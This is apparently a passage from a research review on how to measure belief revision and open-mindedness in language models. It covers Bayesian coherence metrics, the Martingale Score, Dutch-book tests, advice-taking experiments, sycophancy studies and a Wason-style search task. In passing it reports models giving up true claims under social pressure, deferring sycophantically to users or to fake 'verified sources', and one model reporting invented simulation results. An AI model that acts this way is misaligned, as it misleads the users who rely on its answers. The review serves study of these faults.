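Another check works even when models hardly vary. If models and people differ only in the trait, the gap between their average scores on each item should be proportional to the item's loading. Suppose models are half a standard deviation more open-minded than people, and two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. The gaps should be about 0.4 and 0.2 points. If they are 1.4 and −0.3 instead, no single difference in open-mindedness can explain both, and at least one item's intercept must differ between the two groups.

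Neither check can detect a bias towards the approved answer that runs through the whole questionnaire. The position paper points out that models, unlike people, can be altered and tested again, and researchers can use this to look for such a bias. A team could train one copy of an open-weight model to correct its answers when the evidence warrants it, and another copy only to praise open-mindedness. The first copy's score should rise if the questionnaire measures belief revision, whereas a rise in only the second copy's score would mean that it measures praise for open-mindedness.

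## Belief-updating tasks scored against the rules of probability

To check an open-mindedness score against behaviour, a researcher needs to measure how well each model revises its beliefs. One way is to compare how far the model's credence moves with how far it should move under Bayes' rule. But the researcher must first measure the model's credence, and the available methods can give different results.

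### Finding out what a model's credence is

To measure a model's credence that a bill will pass this year, a researcher can allow only two answers, T and F, and read off the probability that the model gives to each. Some companies don't provide these probabilities, and the method captures an answer that the model gives without reasoning first. Asking for a percentage works with any model. The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model answers T in 21 of 30 runs, the estimate is 0.70, but its standard error is about 0.08, so small updates are hard to detect.

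Bets provide a different kind of evidence because they show how a model acts on its credence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' bets on open questions from the forecasting website Metaculus with credences elicited from token probabilities and stated percentages. After eliciting the credences, they told each model the market's probability, gave it a limited sum of money and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

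If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs $0.40, the market price implies a probability of 40%. A model whose credence is 60% values the contract at $0.60, so it should buy. How much it should buy depends on its goal. To maximise its expected money, it should stake everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should stake (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or a third of its money. The researchers tried both goals.

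In every condition, each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its credence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Most models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain the result. The bets weren't random either, because each model mostly chose the same side under both goals.

The market price is evidence, so a sensible model might move its credence towards the price. That would explain smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side. A model that moves from 60% to 45% after seeing a price of 40% should still buy. Either the models didn't act on their credences, or the researchers didn't measure those credences correctly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so a study of belief revision should elicit credences in at least two ways and report each result.

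### Checking updates against the model's own likelihoods

Pal and colleagues also tested belief revision with the records of diabetes patients. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and weight, and read its credence that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and read its credence again. To apply Bayes' rule, they also elicited how probable the new measurements would be with and without diabetes.

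The average squared difference between the model's new credence and the Bayesian one ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The square roots of these figures correspond to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the credence based on all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than the credence based on some of them. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, and a poor estimate of how probable the measurements were would have counted as a poor update.

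Imran and colleagues measure the same kind of consistency with a correlation, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). Calculating it requires three probabilities for each pair of hypotheses. In one of their examples, one hypothesis is that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, and the other is that it is William Shakespeare.

1. **Prior.** How probable does the model find each name after "My favourite author is"?
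2. **Likelihood.** Once the text names the favourite author, how probable is it that the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers"?
3. **Posterior.** How probable is each name once the text contains that preference?

The researchers get each probability from a separate instance of the model, so that it can't adjust one to fit another. They then calculate

expected update = log [P(E | Austen) / P(E | Shakespeare)]

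observed update = log [P(Austen | E) / P(Shakespeare | E)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)].

If a model follows Bayes' rule, its updates equal those implied by its own likelihoods. The BCC is the correlation between the actual and implied updates across 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. It would be about zero if the model's updates were unrelated to its likelihoods.

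The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. It rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among the larger models in the main comparison, GPT-2's updates went in the expected direction 68% of the time, and the other models' updates did so about three-quarters of the time.

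All of these were base models, without assistant training, and were much smaller than today's leading systems. The test also concerns what an imagined speaker will say next, and a model can predict an Austen reader's tastes consistently without having any view of its own to revise.

### When every update is half the right size

A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.50 in a hypothesis and sees one of four pieces of evidence. Its credence always moves in the right direction, but its log odds change by half as much as they should.

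| Likelihood ratio | Expected update | Observed update | Correct credence | Model's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +2.20 | +1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +1.39 | +0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1/9 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The correlation between the two update columns is exactly 1, so this model would have a perfect BCC. A model that updated twice as much as it should would also have a perfect BCC. The error appears in the slope of the line relating observed updates to expected ones, which is 0.5 here and should be 1.

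Imran and colleagues also report this slope, which lies between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in their main comparison. On average, these models therefore updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. Random error in the expected updates also flattens the slope, so caution does not explain the whole shortfall. The researchers found flatter slopes where the evidence was less probable text, and many of their sentences are long and improbable. The wording of such a sentence can greatly change its probability while giving little evidence about the speaker's favourite author.

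Squared error would catch the half-size updates, but Imran and colleagues rejected it as their main measure because a model that has learned nothing can look perfectly coherent. If a model gives every word the same probability, its expected and observed updates are both zero, so its error is zero. The correlation can't be calculated for such a model. Reporting the correlation and the slope together catches half-size updates without giving such a model a perfect score.

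The slope can also change within one conversation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent who might be one of two types. Each type chose option A with a different probability, so every move was like a ball drawn from one of two urns. The researchers calculated the expected updates from the opponents' actual strategies, so a model couldn't look coherent just because it misjudged the evidence consistently.

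The researchers measured the model's credence by asking for it and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's type from the network's internal activity. In the probe's readings, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first, but the slope later fell below 1. The BCC of these readings had dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden player, it had dropped that far by the third turn.

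The probe may cause part of this decline. As with the urns, each repeated observation should change the odds by the same factor, but a probe may not distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

Sobotka and colleagues also found a gap between belief and action like the one in the betting study. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play. The probe was also more accurate than the model's stated beliefs in four of five comparisons, so a researcher who relied on stated beliefs would have underestimated what the models had inferred.

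### Predicting an update before the evidence arrives

Under the rules of probability, a reasoner's current credence equals the average of the credences they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is. This is called the martingale property. A reasoner who expects the next piece of evidence to raise their confidence should therefore already be more confident.

In the earlier two-urn example, suppose the credence in the mostly red urn is 0.70. The next ball will be red with probability 0.58, which would raise the credence to 0.845, or blue with probability 0.42, which would lower it to 0.50. The probability-weighted average of the two new credences is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.70, the same as the current credence. The reasoner expects the credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

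He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. They collect a model's credences on many questions before and after it reasons, then fit the line

change in credence = constant + M × prior credence + error.

M, the Martingale Score, should be zero because the prior shouldn't predict the change. If M is 0.10, a claim that starts at 0.80 will change by 0.05 more, on average, than a claim that starts at 0.30. A positive score means the model tends to drift towards the side it already favours, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

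The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of material: forecasting questions, value questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and material. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on value questions. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the drift over a whole chain could be larger. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

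One instruction told models to think critically and be open to counter-evidence. On forecasting questions, the average score for step-by-step reasoning was 0.018 with this instruction and 0.031 with no instruction. On value questions, where entrenchment was greatest, the instruction made little difference: the average was about 0.09 with it and 0.10 with no instruction.

These results depend on how the researchers measured credence. They had another model, GPT-4o, estimate how confident each stage of the reasoning sounded. Other models and two human raters gave similar estimates, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, but all of them read the same text. Prose often becomes more decisive as it nears a conclusion. If a model hedged at the start and wrote firmly at the end, the score would be positive even if its token probabilities hadn't changed.

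A positive score could also come from a model correcting its own excessive caution, but forecasting results from He and colleagues suggest that this isn't the usual explanation. Such a model might begin at 0.60 when it already has reason to be at 0.80, or at 0.40 when it should be at 0.20, and reasoning would then move its credences away from 0.50. If this were usually the case, higher scores should go with better forecasts, and He and colleagues found the opposite. Step-by-step forecasts with a score near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would get, while those with a score of 0.04 had a Brier score above 0.25. The association didn't hold for paper decisions, and it can't be tested on value questions because they have no correct answers.

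A larger problem with using the test to measure belief revision is that a model that never changes its mind has a Martingale Score of exactly zero, the ideal result. The half-size updater also comes close to the ideal. With the urns and prior credences of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, its score would be about 0.03, which a small study might not distinguish from zero. He and colleagues also examined only how models reason by themselves, and leave responses to new outside evidence to future research.

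The probability a model gives an answer can drift even when the only new text is the model's own answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with their earlier answers visible. The average probability of each option should have stayed the same, but it shifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

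The unusual instruction to keep answering seems to have caused some of the drift. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% when told to keep answering. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given separately reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Extra training reduced the drift further but didn't reliably improve calibration. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning.

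### Dutch books

Credences can also conflict with one another at a single moment. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose that person money whatever happens. One exists only if the person's credences break the rules of probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models' forecasts for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever the outcome. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. Someone who bought at those prices would pay $1.05 for two contracts, exactly one of which will pay $1, and so would lose five cents whoever won.

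They used ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- **Normalisation.** The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, which the election forecasts don't.
- **Monotonicity.** A more demanding claim can't be more probable than a less demanding one. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.
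- **Extensionality.** Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures".

When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, models broke the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B did so in one of 30.

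The researchers counted any discrepancy as a failure, even one percentage point, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone would stop many pairs of answers from adding up to exactly 1. At least one pair is also not a true restatement, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Within one conversation, a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%, so consistency may show that the model can subtract, not that it had a settled credence beforehand. Questionnaires have the same problem when the model can still see earlier items.

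### Working out the right answer when told to

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could calculate a Bayesian update from information in the prompt. They invented worlds containing eight kinds of protein and six laboratory tests, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The prompt gave the prior credence in each protein and the distribution of its properties. After each test result, the model had to state its new credences.

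In an example with four proteins, a single test result left two serious candidates, with correct credences of 0.967 and 0.033. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It gave the right candidate the higher credence, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of about 29 to 1. With reasoning on, it gave the correct credences.

The researchers scored the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over all the hypotheses,

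correct credence × log (correct credence / model's credence).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of credences match. For Gemma's answer without reasoning, it is 0.967 × log(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × log(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32. The formula heavily penalizes ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. This suits a test of belief revision, because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero.

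A harder version had no exact formula for the update. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a computer simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results. It gave one protein a credence of 0.847, when the correct value was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it answered 0.266. In a game of Twenty Questions, the researchers derived the correct updates from Gemma's own answers about each animal. With reasoning, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

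*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* describes a simpler way to score the same game, by tracking the probability that a model assigns to the true answer after each turn. Recent Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions, but further training taught models to update.

The protein experiment is strong evidence that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule, and it weakens the case for generalizing from the poor results of models that answer in a single letter. But it measures this ability under favourable conditions, because the prompt identifies the task as a probability problem and gives the strength of the evidence. People often fail for a different reason. Like the students in the Perkins experiment, they may not look for opposing arguments until someone asks.

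### What coherence leaves out

Suppose two models receive evidence that is ten times as probable if a claim is false as if it is true. The first model's credence in the claim falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The second model starts at 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1. The evidence reduces those odds to 99.9 to 1, so its credence falls to 0.990. Both models followed Bayes' rule exactly, and their log odds changed by the same amount, but the second model's credence barely changed. It would take three independent pieces of such evidence in total to bring that credence down to about 0.50.

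Whether the second model is closed-minded depends on where its prior of 0.999 came from. That prior would be reasonable for the claim that Paris is in France but dogmatic for the claim that a particular start-up will succeed. The coherence tests can't distinguish these cases because they take the prior as given.

A model can also be coherent because it misjudges the evidence. A conspiracy theorist may say that conspirators would issue an official denial anyway, so the denial is equally likely whether or not the conspiracy is real. Given those likelihoods, the denial should not change the theorist's belief at all. A model that reasoned this way would score well on any test that takes the likelihoods from the model itself, as the BCC does.

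The next table shows which faults each measure would detect. "Slope" and "BCC" refer to the versions that use the model's own likelihoods.

| Fault | BCC | Slope | Martingale Score | Dutch-book tests | Distance from a known correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | No score | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Moves half as far as it should | No | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |
| Drifts towards its own side whatever the evidence | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
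| Mistakes strong evidence for weak and updates to match | No | No | Barely | No | Yes |

The measure in the last column looks best, but it requires evidence of known strength, which researchers have only in games and artificial worlds. For ordinary questions, the Martingale Score comes closest to measuring actively open-minded thinking (AOT), because it detects drift towards one's own side, which resembles myside bias. The slope measures a different part of AOT, the readiness to revise a belief far enough. Dutch-book tests reveal almost nothing about open-mindedness, because a dogmatist's credences can follow the rules of probability perfectly.

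Fitting separate slopes for supporting and opposing evidence would measure more directly how fairly a model treats opposing evidence. If those slopes were 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, a single combined slope might be about 0.7, which would look like general caution and hide the bias. The separate slopes could show the bias, provided that the likelihoods came from outside the model.

AOT also includes searching for evidence, which was the behaviour it predicted best in the studies by Haran and colleagues. Most of the tests here give the model the evidence. The exceptions are Twenty Questions and the protein worlds, where the model chooses what to ask or test. Filbry and colleagues compared the model's final credence in the truth with that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own tests. That comparison includes search, but it doesn't show whether a shortfall came from choosing tests badly or from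 updating badly on the results.

### Forecasting and calibration in late 2026

Forecasting tournaments test how well a system's probability estimates match outcomes that nobody knew in advance. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Wilson reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

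Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the near tie applies only to the strongest systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports similar results. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing comparison of their forecasts with those of AI systems.

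Overall scores like these reward knowledge and calibration together. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reported calibration separately for an earlier group of models. Five of them forecast 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster would get by giving every event a 40% chance, the share of events that happened.

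The calibration error reported for GPT-5.2 is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but only one of the model's 300 probabilities was below 50%. The model seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". If so, its calibration error would be at least 0.15, because its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%. The model would still be overconfident, but its error would be much closer to Claude's.

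Newer systems may also do better on the tests of belief revision. The betting study and the Martingale Score study used models from 2024 and 2025, when the best bots trailed the professionals by roughly 9 to 20 points per question. But a good forecast could come from sound background knowledge despite a poor response to recent news. Researchers could check how a bot responds to news by recording its forecasts on the same questions every week. If forecasts above 50% tended to keep rising and those below 50% tended to keep falling, the bot would be failing the martingale test on real evidence, even if it ranked high in the tournament.

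## Belief-updating tasks that use advice, argument and search

People rarely give a chatbot evidence of known strength. They offer opinions, paste in documents and argue, and the model has to work out how much weight to give each. Tasks built from such material are closer to ordinary use than tasks about urns or invented proteins, but a good response is harder to define.

### Advice from an adviser of known accuracy

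Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoided this difficulty by telling the model how reliable its adviser was. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then reported what another language model had supposedly answered, and asked for a final choice. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could vary three things independently:

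- **Visibility.** The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- **Advice.** The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave a blank answer.
- **Accuracy.** The prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50% (pure chance), 60% and so on up to 100%.

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations. The researchers estimated its confidence from its token probabilities, after rescaling them to match its accuracy. Experimenters can hide a model's first answer from it, which they can't do with people, who remember what they have just said.

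The model's final answer differed from its first answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The gap was widest when the adviser disagreed, with rates of 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 when the advice was blank and therefore gave no evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to the advice. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.60 in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser has answered correctly, which happens 70% of the time. The credence in B should become

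(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39.

The model should therefore switch to A, but without much confidence. If the adviser had chosen B, the model's credence in B should have risen to 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78. In general, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

Gemma switched much more readily than that. When its first answer was hidden, it usually switched after a 70% adviser disagreed, unless its confidence was above about 0.96. When its confidence was below 0.77, it switched more often than not even if the adviser was at chance level and so gave no useful information. Some of these switches were random, because the model also changed hidden answers when the advice was blank. But its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after disagreement, and only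 1.10 times as far after agreement. In the example above, moving 2.58 times as far would lower the credence from 0.60 to about 0.06.

The ideal calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, but the prompt described an adviser trained on the same dataset. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, agreement would be weaker evidence and disagreement stronger. For instance, if both were right on 50% of questions instead of the 42% that independence implies, the ideal credences would be 0.33 after disagreement and 0.71 after agreement. Shared mistakes could explain part of the asymmetry, but they don't come close to explaining a fall to 0.06.

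Overweighting criticism and favouring a visible answer have opposite effects on confidence, so they largely cancel out when both are present. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was on average only 0.086 above the ideal. An ordinary chat always shows the model its earlier answers, so Gemma would have seemed close to ideal in a test with that format, and both faults would have been missed.

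The researchers ruled out copying as an explanation. In an easy task about odd and even numbers, they showed Gemma a wrong answer as its own, and it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model, the effect of visibility disappeared. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. Newer models have long since replaced all of these.

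### A newer test of the visible answer

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested a related effect on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released in February 2026. On one set of questions, which the model answers correctly only some of the time, a one-line note naming a wrong option turned 27.6% of its correct answers into wrong ones when the prompt left out the model's earlier work, and 1.9% when the prompt included it. A note naming the right option also had less effect when the earlier work was included, correcting 23.3% of wrong answers rather than 80.2%.

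This supports the finding that a visible answer makes a model less likely to change its answer, but not the idea that the visible answer has to be the model's own. The same text protected correct answers just as well when it was labelled "another participant's worked solution". However, Qwen saw several sentences of reasoning, which may be persuasive whoever wrote them, whereas Gemma, in the other experiment, saw a single letter. Ni also tried quoting a bare answer from another participant, which could have settled whether ownership matters, but about a fifth of the model's outputs in that condition hit the length limit and the result was inconclusive.

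The position of the advice also matters. On questions that Qwen otherwise almost never missed, a wrong note without an argument caused the most errors when it came just before the model's answer. The same note with a false argument caused the most errors when it came before the question, where the model erred 67% of the time. Researchers comparing opinions with arguments therefore need to test both in each position, or they may attribute an effect of position to the arguments.

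### Separating evidence from social pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured responses to pressure and to evidence separately. When a model answered a question correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with information supporting the right answer. In a variant, the user presented the content of the note as a personal opinion, beginning "I think". All four of the small open models tested corrected fewer mistakes in this variant, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This suggests that they were not simply deferring to the user, because the user's endorsement should then have made the note more persuasive.

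Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found something similar in four much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Models accepted the same false claim far more often from an apparently credible source than from a user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When a user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the more trustworthy source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models agree with a user's false belief largely because they treat weak testimony as stronger evidence than it is.

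To test the rival explanation that models agree in order to please, the researchers varied who would see the answer. Models deferred to the user's belief at about the same rate whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. But models in both conditions were also told that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed any reason to please from the start.

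Work on models' internals suggests that deferring to users and deferring to sources involve overlapping but not identical processes. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models to zero, choosing them only from examples of giving way to users. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, removed patterns of internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern for users cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. A test of sycophancy towards users therefore can't replace a test with documents or search results. Kumar and Chopra also found that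 a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of correct answers in all of the eight models except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

How a user pushes an answer seems to matter less than whether they push it at all. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models adopted a pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, 12.9% when the user added fallacious arguments, and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of a conversation, 84% began after the first push.

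*BASIL* (2025) scores sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating, rather than just counting changed answers. One measure estimates sycophancy after controlling for rational responses to evidence, and the other estimates how far sycophancy moves a model's beliefs from those that Bayes' rule would produce. Researchers can use both on questions with no known correct answer. But if a score of this kind relied on the model's own estimate of the user's reliability, a model that rated users as nearly infallible could defer to them every time and still score as rational.

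A more complete experiment would vary evidence and pressure independently on the same questions. Take two-option questions on which a model has a credence of 0.80 in its answer. The evidence is a contrary report from a source with a stated accuracy of 80%, which should change the odds from 4:1 to 1:1. The pressure is a user who insists that the answer is wrong. The prompt explains that a coin toss decides whether the user objects, so the objection carries no information. Four invented models might then end with these credences:

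| Model | Neither | Pressure only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moved only by pressure | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Moved by both | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Never moves | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If an objecting user always delivers the evidence, a study would include only the "neither" and "both" conditions, and a model moved only by pressure would get the same result as the ideal model. The full design distinguishes the two. Researchers could extend it with supporting evidence and users who agree, to look for the asymmetry in Gemma's responses.

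### Arguments about questions with no agreed answer

Many arguments concern questions with no answer key, such as whether schools should require uniforms. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) uses 107 such questions from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s ProCon website, along with the site's arguments for and against. It defines a model as open-minded on an issue if the model's stance under one set of arguments differs from its stance under another.

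The researchers asked each question in neutral wording with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with a 3:1 majority for one side, and with equal numbers on both sides. A set of arguments adds to the score only if it reverses the model's usual stance. It then adds the change in the share of "pro" answers, multiplied by 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a 3:1 majority and 1 for one-sided arguments. For example, if a model answers "pro" 67% of the time with no arguments and 14% of the time when three of four arguments are "con", that set adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06. The researchers add up these amounts for each issue, divide by 9 and multiply by 100, then average over the issues.

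Of the five models that answered all 107 questions, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 7.14, and Llama 3.1 405B lowest, at 5.19. On the ten issues that had divided those models most, Grok 3 scored 10.58, the highest of nine models. Despite these low scores, arguments could have a large effect. With only arguments against the Affordable Care Act in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time; a single argument in its favour reduced that to 6.7% of the time.

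The formula partly explains the low scores. Suppose a model always answers "pro" when given no arguments, switches completely to "con" whenever most of the arguments are "con", and otherwise keeps its answer. It follows the balance of argument perfectly but scores only (2 + 1)/9 × 100, or about 33. To score 100, it would have to answer "con" even when every argument was "pro". The formula also gives the most weight to balanced arguments, but a model that reverses its stance after reading equally good cases for both sides might be reconsidering a prejudice or might just be unstable.

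Refusals may also have helped Opus 4 reach the top of the ranking. When the prompt contained no arguments, Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83% of the time, but it stopped refusing when arguments were included. The formula counts a refusal as a separate stance, so going from a refusal to any opinion can count as a change of mind.

Triedman and Shmatikov say that no score is right or wrong, and that their measure amounts to susceptibility to manipulation. This reading is sensible because movement alone shows neither fairness to both sides nor well-placed confidence, which are the standards of actively open-minded thinking (AOT). A model with no settled views would move the most. Even without an answer key, researchers could check whether equally strong arguments move a model equally far in each direction, and whether repeating an argument in other words moves it at all. A fair-minded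 model should pass both checks on matters of opinion, such as school uniforms, as well as on questions with correct answers, such as arithmetic.

### Knowing when to keep a belief

An early benchmark, Belief-R, tested whether models could tell relevant from irrelevant information. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) gave models two premises, for example that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. The model could conclude that she will study late in the library. When a third premise was that she will study late if the library stays open, the model was supposed to answer instead that she may or may not study there. When the third premise was that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the model was supposed to keep its conclusion.

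The score was the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of item, and the best of about 30 models scored around 50%. A model that always kept its conclusion, or always withdrew it, would also score 50%, with 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

The answer key is debatable, however. The question asked what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true, and by strict logic she will study late whatever the library's hours. The researchers based the key on the majority view of human annotators, so a model that followed strict logic would lose marks. The models tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also far behind current ones.

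Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would abandon claims they should keep under almost any pressure, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and the roundness of the Earth. In conversations of up to 20 turns, a user appealed to friendship, exploited small concessions and argued that a program trained on data can't really know anything. The user never offered evidence against the claim. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false statement or explicitly suspended judgement.

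Appeals to trust and partnership were enough to make all eight models available in October 2025 give in, typically within three to eight turns. Their successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, often resisted those appeals but gave in later, after philosophical arguments about the limits of their knowledge and comments on their own debating tactics.

These results show that models can capitulate, but not that they often do. The researchers recorded a failure if a model gave way in any of five runs, so a model that gave way in one conversation in ten would have a 41% chance of failing on any given claim. The published results also don't separate endorsing a false claim, such as "The Earth is flat", from suspending judgment, as in "I can't be certain of anything", which is a respectable philosophical position, though unhelpful in a chatbot. The same script was not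 tried on people, so there is no human comparison. The study is still useful here because it tests whether a model holds on to a belief when the arguments give no reason to drop it, a part of good belief revision that MillStone doesn't test.

### Searching for evidence against a guess

In all of these tasks the model is given the evidence, but AOT also includes searching for it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on how people search for evidence.

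Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but that result couldn't reveal the mistake because the triple fits both the guess and the rule. Testing 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess.

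Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models 80 such games with various rules. In each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit the rule. The researchers divided the number of proposed triples that broke the model's current guess by the number that fit it. A low ratio indicates confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a guess rather than evidence against it. In Wason's experiment, the ratio was 1.79 for the six people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others.

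The researchers tested eight models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. Every ratio was below 1, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Higher ratios went with higher success rates. The researchers then tried two prompts based on techniques that help people. In "Think-in-Opposites", the model must reverse some property of its last triple, and in "Dual-Goal", it must find two complementary rules instead of one. In models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to about 56%. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped only slightly and Dual-Goal made results somewhat worse.

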